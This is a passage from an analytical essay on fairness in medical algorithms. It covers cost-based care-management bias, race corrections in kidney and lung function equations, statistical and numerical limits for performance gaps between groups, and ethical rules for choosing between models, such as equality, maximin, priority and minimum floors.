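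When Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against illness, they found a large gap between Black and white patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often.

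Costs are a poor guide to need because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport and work, as well as mistrust of medicine and doctors' treatment of Black patients. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would still have understated Black patients' needs. Chen and colleagues' decomposition would not have revealed this problem, because when cost is the outcome, it measures only errors in predicting cost.

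To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which is unavailable when an algorithm makes its predictions, so a corrected algorithm would not achieve the same increase.

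The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each algorithm's scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
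| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the other two columns changed by less than five percentage points.

Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. This result is a reason for caution about Grote and Keeling's hope that a clinician can make up for an unequal model.

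The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The bias could arise without anyone intending it. Costs were easy to obtain and precisely recorded, much of the industry predicted them, and the programme aimed partly to save money. These reasons are a weak excuse, however, because the developer could remove most of the bias without recruiting new patients or inventing a new test.

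### Race in kidney equations

The most tempting excuse for a performance gap is that people's bodies differ. Kidney function equations are a useful test of this excuse because they included a race correction for about two decades.

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure it directly by infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it, but they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Of two common equations for this estimate, MDRD raised the result for Black patients by 21.2% and CKD-EPI raised it by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

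This could affect access to a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, US patients can begin to accrue waiting time once their GFR falls to about 20. If the CKD-EPI equation gave a white patient an estimate of 18, it would give a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. The Black patient's kidneys would have to get worse before they could begin accruing time.

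Defenders of the correction argue that Black patients have higher creatinine on average, so an uncorrected equation would make their kidneys look worse than they are. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations when their directly measured GFR was the same. If so, the Black patient in the example probably had healthier kidneys than the white patient, and the equation correctly gave them different estimates.

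Critics objected that race is a social category that hospitals record inconsistently and that fits people of mixed ancestry badly. Its meaning also varies from place to place. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025), the Black participants whose data were used to develop one recent set of equations were African Americans, while those for another set came from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. An average difference found in one of these populations may not hold in the other, let alone for a particular patient.

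Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020 that considered 26 approaches, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) describes the debate as a "duel over accuracy". Some people thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to reduce race to a yes-or-no variable. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race, and the US transplant network made race-free estimates compulsory in July 2022.

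The new equation shifted error between groups more than it reduced it. It tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease; some of them may have been better off with it.

The main expected gains for Black patients are earlier diagnosis and earlier access to transplants. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that one in three Black patients at the Mass General Brigham health system changed category after it adopted a race-free calculation. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the 2022 transplant rule applied only to new registrations, so it did not help Black patients already on the waiting list.

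A lower estimate may also harm patients, because it can make them ineligible for a drug or lead doctors to reduce the dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Without the race term, the number of patients who were ineligible or needed a lower dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. However, the simulation deleted the term from the 2009 equation, and doing so lowers estimates for Black patients more than switching to the refitted 2021 equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found minimal effects on diabetes drugs when the estimates of 300 Black patients were recalculated with the 2021 equation. Whether a lower dose is harmful also depends on the patient's true GFR, which comparing equations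 cannot establish.

A better measurement avoids much of this dispute. Cystatin C is another blood marker of kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine had the same average error, −1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants. The estimate for Black participants was imprecise, with a confidence interval from −6.1 to 2.6. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), a study of English patients with moderate kidney disease, race-free equations based on creatinine alone were less accurate in Black people than in white people. Equations that included cystatin C showed no such difference.

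When the same input means different things in different groups, Petersen and colleagues describe two remedies, making separate predictions for each group or gathering additional inputs. The race term was a crude version of separate predictions, and cystatin C is an additional input. The difference in creatinine was real in the American data, but it didn't justify a permanent gap or a permanent race term.

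### Race in lung equations

Doctors test lung function by measuring how much air a patient can blow out and comparing it with the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. From 2012, a widely used set of equations also gave separate averages for four ethnic groups. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) says this was done because Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower than white people's at the same age, sex and height.

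Suppose the equations predict 4 litres for a white patient and 13% less, about 3.5 litres, for a Black patient. If each blows out 3 litres, the white patient reaches 75% of the predicted volume and the Black patient 86%. The Black patient looks healthier and is less likely to get further tests.

Researchers can check whether a correction for kidney function is accurate by measuring GFR directly. Lung function is judged against the average for healthy people, so researchers have to decide whether a group's lower average is harmless. Polluted air or poor housing could lower lung function in a whole group, and a separate average for that group would then make the damage look normal. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that ancestry contributes to differences in lung function but says that race is no substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures also contribute.

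Researchers can instead check which equations better predict what happens to patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events. Adjusting for race may also lead doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone, a weighted average of the race-specific ones.

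The change has greatly affected who counts as ill. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, studied 1,533 children. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) notes that the new equation labels fewer white patients abnormal and predicts outcomes such as breathlessness and death at least as well as the old ones. It adds that the recommended equations for the related tests of total lung capacity and gas transfer still come from white populations.

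The choice of average moves the line between normal and abnormal results but does not show who needs treatment. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) accept that shared genetic and environmental factors may explain some differences between populations, and call for a review of clinical decisions based on fixed thresholds. That seems right, because a patient who cannot climb the stairs needs help whichever average is used to judge their result.

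### Is an unavoidable gap unfair?

Carruthers and colleagues think a gap can be fair if nobody can close it. Where a constraint is outside our control, they define equity as "equal departure from the attainable maximum". Suppose the best possible model would catch 95% of cases in group A and 85% in group B. If a hospital's model catches 90% in A and 80% in B, it is equitable by this definition because it falls five points short in each group. A model that caught 85% in both groups would be inequitable, because it would fall ten points short in A and not at all in B.

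This view is reasonable because it is odd to call someone unfair for failing to do the impossible, and demanding equality in such a case could only make the model worse for A. But the best attainable performance is hard to know because it depends on the available measurements. Before anyone used cystatin C, a developer might sincerely have reported that no model could do better than one using creatinine.

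Petersen and colleagues argue that none of the causes they examine makes a gap impossible to fix. Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, likewise deny that algorithmic bias is inevitable. Which tests exist and which patients they suit depend partly on what funders paid for and whom researchers studied. A developer can therefore be unable to avoid a gap this year even though it results from choices other people made over decades.

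This reply could make almost every gap unacceptable, since someone with unlimited money could shrink almost any of them. But a hospital that spends millions on a small gap has less to spend on other patients. Petersen and colleagues themselves call equal performance an aspirational goal that may be hard to reach. A more useful test is whether anyone could reduce the gap without unreasonable expense or harm. By this test, the care-management algorithm's gap is clearly unacceptable. A gap due to breast tissue in X-rays might be acceptable if better images required a scan with more radiation for every woman.

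The World Health Organization, quoted by Chin and colleagues, defines equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable, or remediable differences" among groups. The word "remediable" matters because an unavoidable difference may still have a remedy. If a model misses more disease in one group because of that group's anatomy, the developer may have done nothing wrong, but the hospital can still tell its doctors not to rely on a negative result in that group and offer those patients another test.

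The burden of proof should fall on whoever offers the excuse. A developer who says that a gap is unavoidable should at least show that the labels mean the same thing in both groups, that adding data from more patients no longer narrows the gap, and that it has looked for better measurements. This evidence would show only that the developer was not negligent. The 40 patients in group B whom the model missed would still have an untreated disease, and how much that matters depends on what the disease does to them.

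## How large and how harmful a gap must be

A hospital does not have the resources to correct every gap it finds. Hoche and colleagues suggest that developers decide which ones to correct by weighing five factors: statistical significance, the size of the gap, the number of patients it affects, the severity of the errors and the prevalence of the disease. They deliberately set no numerical limits for these factors.

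### Weighing a gap

In their framework, a statistically significant gap generally indicates that some correction may be appropriate. But significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested models that predict whether a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital, using 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. With so much data, even differences of one or two percentage points in error rates between Black and white patients were highly significant. (The same results list a ten-point gap as non-significant, which is hard to believe with so many patients.)

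Developers should consider how large a performance gap is. Hoche and colleagues think minor differences need no correction, even if they are statistically significant, because they are unlikely to put anyone at a tangible disadvantage. Wang and colleagues likewise consider exact equality too restrictive, since enforcing it may reduce accuracy or increase bias against other groups. They would use measured gaps mainly to choose the least biased of several models.

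Simple arithmetic connects the size of a gap in sensitivity to the number of patients affected and the prevalence of the disease:

Extra missed cases = patients in the group × prevalence × gap in sensitivity

If 20% of the 1,000 people in group B are ill and the model's sensitivity is ten percentage points lower for that group, it will miss 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 extra cases. If only 2% were ill, the same gap would lead to two extra missed cases.

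The harm also depends on what each error does to a patient. For a serious condition that needs immediate treatment, Hoche and colleagues would accept more false alarms to avoid missed cases. But recorded errors can give a misleading picture of who is harmed. In Wang and colleagues' study, one common risk score missed 71% of white patients' readmissions in Florida and 59% of Black patients', while Black patients had more false alarms. The higher miss rate may not mean that white patients were harmed more, because Black patients had more serious illnesses on average and longer stays. The researchers suggest that some white patients returned to hospital when their risk was low, while some Black patients put off care they needed. If so, some of the false alarms were patients with unmet needs, and a hospital that cut their support to save money would be taking it from sicker people. Discharge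 records can't confirm this explanation, but it is a good reason not to assume that every recorded error is equally harmful.

Hoche and colleagues reject fixed limits because the acceptable gap depends on the clinical setting. Each model has its own biases, developers can rarely predict how these will affect patients' health, and correcting one group's results may make another's worse. For similar reasons, they doubt that legislation will contain effective fairness requirements. They do say that a correction should not push the model's performance below the standard of care, though they don't put a number on this limit. If developers can't make a model fair without crossing it, the hospital should not use the model, or should use it only for patients for whom it works well.

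### An intensive-care model

Hoche and colleagues applied the framework to their own model, which warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation may fail within 12 hours. They trained and tested it on records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, where 65% of the patients were men. Because a missed failure can be fatal, they made sensitivity their main measure and counted a failure as detected if the model had raised an alarm in the preceding 12 hours. The records did not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so the researchers could not check for gaps on either.

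The researchers estimated that among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same number of failures, the model would miss 23 more failures in the men than in the women. They described the gap as statistically significant but small, and wrote that it could be considered ethically acceptable.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common failures were. The 23 extra misses would be a gap in sensitivity of 2.3 percentage points if the 1,000 men had 1,000 failures between them, but 11.5 points if they had 200. Either way, a unit with Bern's mix of patients would miss about 15 more failures per 1,000 patients than it would if the model worked as well for men as for women. Staff might notice some of those failures without an alarm, but a test on old records cannot show how many.

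Sensitivity was also lower in patients under 65. Hoche and colleagues considered this acceptable in principle, because younger patients face a lower risk of serious harm when the model is wrong. This is plausible, since a younger body may withstand a period of low blood pressure better. But the paper gives no figures for the difference in risk, and a young patient who dies loses more years of life. The argument also requires evidence about patients whose circulation is already failing, since young people's better average health isn't enough to support it.

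The gap was largest for neurological patients, for whom sensitivity was only 48%. Hoche and colleagues traced this to the label. The hospital did not directly record circulatory failure, so the researchers defined it as high blood lactate together with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. Doctors often give neurological patients drugs to keep their blood pressure high, so a pressure that is normal for someone else may be dangerously low for them. The researchers proposed raising the cut-off for these patients by 10 mmHg. After this change, sensitivity rose to 63.1% and the gap fell from 34.6 to 18.5 percentage points.

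Nearly all of that improvement came from better results for neurological patients. The figures imply that sensitivity in the comparison group fell by only about one point, from roughly 83% to 82%, and the paper reports slightly worse results for respiratory patients. Adjusting the risk scores for each group and training separate models, which are more common remedies, had not helped neurological patients at all. This is good evidence that researchers should look for the cause of a gap before trying to fix it. But the new definition changes which episodes count as failures. If the researchers used it to score the repaired model, as seems likely, the sensitivities before and after the repair refer to different sets of events, and some of the gain may come from that difference.

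### A test that finds almost every gap significant

The statistical test in this case study has a serious flaw. Hoche and colleagues used bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. They drew patients at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until they had a new set as large as the original, then calculated the model's sensitivity for each group in that set. They did this 100 times.

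A researcher would normally calculate the gap in each of the 100 resampled sets and check whether zero falls within the middle 95% of those gaps. Hoche and colleagues instead used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. They applied it to the resampled results as if they were independent observations.

The resampled results all come from the same patients, and a researcher can generate as many as they want. With enough of them, the test will find almost any gap significant, however small the gap or the study. In the small study of groups A and B, which had 60 ill patients in total, the confidence interval for the gap included zero. Yet with 100 resamples, the Mann-Whitney test would typically give a p-value below one in a billion. With five resamples of the same patients, it would often find no significant difference. Hoche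 and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, but that adjusts for the number of comparisons, not the number of resamples.

The gap between men and women may still be real, but this test can't establish it. A developer who copies the method will find nearly every gap statistically significant and will have to rely entirely on judgements about size and harm.

The paper also defines equalized odds as equal AUROC. The usual definition, which *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* uses, requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. A model can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of well patients in one group, and 80% and 10% in another. If the flag is the only score, AUROC is 0.85 in both groups. The model would meet Hoche and colleagues' definition while missing 10% of ill patients in the first group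 and 20% in the second. The mistake has little effect on the case study, which relies mainly on sensitivity, but a developer who used the definition to approve a model could overlook a large gap.

### Small groups

Hoche and colleagues' advice on the number of patients is more controversial. They write that if a hospital will see "only a very limited number of patients" from the group for which the model performs poorly, correcting the gap may do more harm than good overall by making the model less accurate for everyone else. In that case, they would document the problem so that hospitals can restrict the model's use.

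Suppose group B had 50 patients instead of 1,000, and ten of them were ill. The ten-point gap would mean one extra missed case instead of 20. If closing the gap would cause the model to miss two more cases in group A, a hospital that considered only the total number of missed cases would not close it. But regardless of the group's size, each ill patient in B would still have a 20% chance of being missed, compared with 10% in A.

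A hospital that always judged models by their total results across all patients would also tend to favour the majority each time it introduced one. Each decision might look reasonable, but the same minority patients could end up with worse predictions for sepsis, cancer and heart disease.

Performance gaps are also harder to measure in small groups. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients an equivalence test needs to show that a model's sensitivity is similar in two groups. The test needed about 900 patients when the groups were equal in size, and about 2,600 when the disadvantaged group made up a tenth of the patients. For a rarer condition, affecting one person in 100, it needed about 30,700. Gaps in small groups also look less important when they are judged by the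 number of patients affected.

Restricting the model, as Hoche and colleagues suggest, protects a small group from its mistakes but also takes it away from patients who may have been better off with it. For a group of 50, a hospital could instead offer another test or have a doctor review every negative result, which may be cheap even if retraining the model would be expensive or harm other patients. The number of people affected is a good guide to how much a repair would achieve, but it has little bearing on how strong a claim each patient has to better care.

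### Limits set in advance

Developers who judge a gap only after measuring it can usually find a reason to accept it. Hoche and colleagues found lower sensitivity in men and younger patients and gave reasons for tolerating both gaps. Those reasons may be sound, but a company with a product to sell could just as easily call a gap small or the patients low-risk. Even after the repair, the intensive-care model missed about 37 of every 100 failures in neurological patients, and the paper does not say whether that is acceptable.

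Some researchers therefore want hospitals to set limits in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) say that institutions should "predefine acceptable disparities", investigate what causes them, and suspend the system or restrict its use if the harm exceeds the limit. They suggest no figures and offer no evidence that hospitals with such limits treat patients more fairly.

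Watson and colleagues explain how a hospital could set a limit on performance gaps. It would first select the measures that matter most for the task, such as sensitivity where a missed case does the most harm. It would then decide how large a difference is clinically acceptable before calculating how many patients a study needs. They compare this process to planning a clinical trial. Different measures can have different limits, but for some, such as AUROC, it is unclear what limit would be meaningful.

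Watson and colleagues also show how to work backwards from existing data to the narrowest limit that a study could be expected to confirm. This is useful for finding out what a dataset can show, but that limit depends on how many patients the dataset includes. They stress that researchers should normally choose the limit first.

A related idea in medicine is the minimal important difference, the smallest difference in an outcome that patients would care about or that would justify changing their treatment. One way to apply it to a model is to ask when a gap should change what a doctor does next. Among patients the model doesn't flag, about 1.2% are ill in group A and 5.3% in group B. If doctors offer a further test to anyone with at least a 5% risk, they should test the unflagged patients in B but not those in A. If the model's sensitivity in B rose from 80% to just over 81%, the risk for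 unflagged patients in B would fall below 5% and doctors could stop testing them.

This gives a limit with a clinical meaning, but it isn't a complete test of fairness. Because the disease is less common in group A, sensitivity there could fall to about 57% before the risk among unflagged patients reached 5%. The doctor would be right to treat those patients as low-risk, but the model would miss about 43 of the 100 people in A who were ill. A hospital that sets a limit this way would still need to decide how many missed cases it can accept in each group.

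### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit comes from US employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, there may be a problem if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the limit.

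*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how machine learning researchers turned this rule of thumb into a pass mark. In law, failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of discrimination. Regulators with limited resources use it outside court, while judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. As *Algorithmic fairness* explains, unequal selection rates are only the first step in a case, and an employer can respond by showing that the practice is necessary for the job and that no less harmful alternative exists. When researchers turned the rule into a formula, they dropped these later steps and began comparing minorities with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest selection rate. Developers then built the formula into software toolkits for checking AI fairness.

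Medical researchers have used the number too. In the cancer study, the clinical leaders responsible for the model decided beforehand to treat ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias, and they also checked a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11. Setting a limit before seeing the results was good practice, even though the main limit came from hiring. *Trustworthy AI for radar vital signs* reports ratios above 0.8 for men and women as "compliance with the standard disparate impact threshold". The paper defines the ratio as the lower rate divided by the higher one, which can't exceed 1, but it reports values of up to 1.165, so it is unclear which sex the model favoured.

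The original hospital model shows how poorly the rule fits medicine. The ratios below divide the lower figure by the higher one.

| What the hospital compares | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients flagged | 18% | 24% | 0.75 | Fails |
| All patients not flagged | 82% | 76% | 0.93 | Passes |
| Ill patients flagged | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | Passes |
| Ill patients missed | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | Fails |

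The first row is closest to the original rule. If being flagged is a benefit, the model appears to discriminate against A, even though fewer people in A are ill. The result also reverses if the hospital instead counts the patients who were not flagged. Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio depends on which outcome a researcher treats as positive. In hiring, getting the job is clearly the good outcome, but a medical flag may lead to life-saving treatment or to unnecessary surgery.

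Applying the rule to sensitivity avoids the problem with prevalence, but the model still passes if the hospital compares detected cases and fails if it compares missed ones. Watson and colleagues give a similar example in which sensitivity is 75% in a disadvantaged group and 90% in a privileged one. The ratio of 0.83 passes, although the disadvantaged group's miss rate is two and a half times the privileged group's.

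The four-fifths rule is also very lenient for a sensitive model. If the model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group, it can pass while detecting only 76 of 100 in another. Watson and colleagues think this would probably be unacceptable both clinically and ethically. For rare outcomes, the rule can be too strict. A model that flags ten people per 1,000 in one group and seven in another has a ratio of 0.70 and fails over a difference of three patients per 1,000. The rule also applies the same limit to missed cancers as to unnecessary blood tests.

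A hospital also cannot rely on the rule's standing in employment law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The guidelines were still in force when the opinion appeared in June. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive provisions, effective in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has since sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

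As an alternative, Watson and colleagues suggest starting with numbers of patients. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group, a hospital might decide that it must detect at least 90 of 100 in any other. The minimum ratio between the two detection rates is then about 0.95. They offer this as an illustration, not a universal rule, and acknowledge that clinicians may not know how to choose such limits. Still, it is easier to judge how many extra missed cancers are tolerable than to judge what ratio is fair.

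A limit chosen this way can prompt an investigation without deciding its outcome, which is closer to how regulators originally used the four-fifths rule. It would also leave room for the clinical judgement that Hoche and colleagues want to protect. If they had decided beforehand that any gap in sensitivity above ten points needed a response, the repaired intensive-care model would still have exceeded the limit for neurological patients. The developers could have argued that no better label was available, but they would have had to say so and tell staff how to watch for the failures that the model misses.

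## Equality, priority to the worst-off group, or a minimum standard

A hospital that has found a harmful gap still has to decide what result would be fair. Suppose the developer can supply three versions of the model, all with the same specificity. The table labels each version with its sensitivity in group A (100 ill patients) and group B (200 ill patients).

| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed in total | Gap in sensitivity |
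|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/80 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 points |
| 80/80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | None |
| 84/82 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 2 points |

### Four rules for choosing

If sensitivity is the measure that matters, four common rules lead to four different decisions.

| Rule | What it requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | The fewest missed cases overall | 90/80 |
| Strict equality | The smallest gap | 80/80 |
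| Maximin | The highest sensitivity for the worst-served group | 84/82 |
| Floor of 85% | At least 85% sensitivity in every group | None, because all three fall short in B |

The main attraction of the fewest-errors rule is that it counts every missed patient equally, but it ignores how the errors are distributed between groups. A model that caught every case in A and 75% of cases in B would miss 50 patients, the same number as the 90/80 model, so the two would be equally good under this rule.

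Strict equality has the opposite weakness. It ranks the 80/80 model above the 90/80 model, even though the 80/80 model misses ten more patients in A and finds no more in B. A model that missed every case in both groups would also satisfy strict equality.

Maximin, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, permits inequality as long as the worst-served group does as well as possible. It selects the 84/82 model, which finds four more cases in B than the 90/80 model does and six fewer in A. But maximin sets no limit on how much other groups may lose. It would also prefer an 81/80.5 model to the 90/80 model, even though A would lose nine detected cases and B would gain one.

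Derek Parfit's Priority View gives extra weight to people who are worse off, but not unlimited weight. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) applies this view to medical algorithms. Suppose a missed case in B counts *w* times as much as one in A. The weighted total is then 10 + 40*w* for the 90/80 model and 16 + 36*w* for 84/82, so 84/82 is better if *w* is above 1.5. The 81/80.5 model would beat 90/80 only if *w* were above 9, and no weight could make 80/80 the best choice. Nobody can calculate the right weight, but a hospital can use this arithmetic to see which weights its choice implies. Parfit gives the extra weight to people whose lives are worse overall, and lower sensitivity for B doesn't show that people in B have worse lives.

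A floor reflects the view that everyone should have enough, and that inequality above that level is acceptable. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes floors for sensitivity and other measures, which it calls minimum rate constraints. The hospital's decision depends heavily on where the floor is set. A floor of 82% would leave only the 84/82 model, while a floor of 80% would accept all three models, and the hospital would need another rule to choose between them. A floor of 85% would reject all three, and the hospital would still have to decide how to look for the disease.

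Hoche and colleagues ask developers to choose between equality and maximin, which gives priority to the worst-off group. They treat a minimum standard as one version of maximin. They favour maximin when the worst-served group is large or faces greater danger from the model's mistakes. In their intensive-care study, they applied it to neurological patients, even though the correction slightly increased the spread of performance across clinical groups.

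The hospital may have options beyond the three models. Lowering the threshold in B alone might produce a 90/82 model, though it would also cause more false alarms in B. Detection in A has to fall only if the two groups share a constraint, such as a limited number of follow-up scans or a rule that everyone must have the same threshold. If 90/82 is available, the six extra missed cases in A under 84/82 are needless. Maximin alone would not rule out 84/82, because B gets 82% either way.

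### The levelling-down objection

Replacing 90/80 with 80/80 would be levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common methods for making models fair routinely do this.

A hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases in Black patients than in white ones. The developers change some labels from low risk to high risk among the Black patients about whom the model is least certain. This catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and at some point the developers decide that further false alarms would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by changing some white patients' labels from high risk to low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

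Equalizing sensitivity can lower it for the better-served group even if no one intends this. A typical method selects the most accurate model that has equal sensitivity in both groups, whether that is 90%, 80% or any other level. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the method flags more uncertain patients in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served group. Raising the worse-served group's sensitivity all the way to the other group's original level would mean changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

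Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, which use data on income and credit, and the better-off group ended up worse off in both. Using income data, they then set a minimum rate of favourable predictions, which raised women's rate to match men's without changing men's. Reaching a given level of equality this way usually reduces overall accuracy more than moving both groups towards the middle does. In medicine, this would often mean more false alarms.

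Philosophers debated levelling down long before machine learning. In one example, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Critics of strict equality conclude that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

Strict egalitarians reject that conclusion because they think inequality is bad in itself. But most egalitarians also value welfare. They can say that 80/80 is better than 90/80 in one respect but worse overall, because ten more people have an undetected disease. This is a good defence of egalitarianism, but it gives a hospital no reason to choose 80/80.

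Another reply is that levelling down can have indirect benefits. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer could similarly make a model less accurate for the majority to pressure buyers to demand a better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this kind of justification rarely applies, because people who use fairness methods seldom have such a plan. In cancer screening, creating this pressure would also mean missing some patients' tumours.

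Taking something from the better-off group is easier to justify when the good is scarce, because someone else gains from the loss. The care-management programme that selected too few Black patients had limited places, so admitting more of the sickest Black patients would have meant redistributing places from some healthier white patients. Accuracy is not usually scarce in this way, since missing a cancer in one patient doesn't help detect it in another.

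### How often fairness methods lower accuracy

Nobody has established how much accuracy medical models generally lose when performance gaps between groups are narrowed, but several studies have tested many methods on the same data. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. Three penalise a model during training if its scores for ill patients, or for well patients, differ between groups. As the researchers increased the penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity shrank to zero, but AUROC fell and calibration worsened for every group. The methods that aimed to help the worst-served group did no better than balancing the training data so that each group had equal weight. The researchers measured performance against the datasets' automatically generated labels, so some of the measured loss in accuracy may have been reduced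 agreement with faulty labels.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a newer and broader test. It compares 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets, covering 90 combinations of method and dataset.

| Effect compared with the ordinary model | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
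| Both groups did better, or at least no worse | 29 |
| The worse-served group gained and the other lost | 9 |
| The better-served group gained and the other lost | 13 |

Only two of the datasets are medical, and both concern malignant skin disease. Six of the 13 methods lowered average AUROC for both groups in the dataset that compares age groups, but only one did in the dataset that compares lighter and darker skin. Levelling down is therefore common but far from inevitable, and it can depend on the dataset as much as on the method.

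One method that penalises gaps reduced the difference in AUROC between the age groups from 0.041 to 0.031, but AUROC in the worse-served group fell from 0.847 to 0.826. Another method, which randomly distorts training images to add variety, harmed neither group in any of the seven datasets. In the age comparison, it left the worse-served group at 0.847 and improved the other, so the gap widened to 0.050. Under strict equality, that wider gap is a worse result, even though neither group's performance fell.

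In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) report worse results for models that predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They compared four groups defined by race and sex. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method, and 26.2% of those with several, narrowed the gap in error rates. On average the gap grew, while AUROC fell by 0.011 with one method and 0.048 with several. The best combination reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and lowered AUROC by about 0.01. The test data contained only about 350 strokes, so chance may explain some of these changes. Souligne and colleagues report AUROC only for all patients together, so readers cannot tell which groups lost accuracy.

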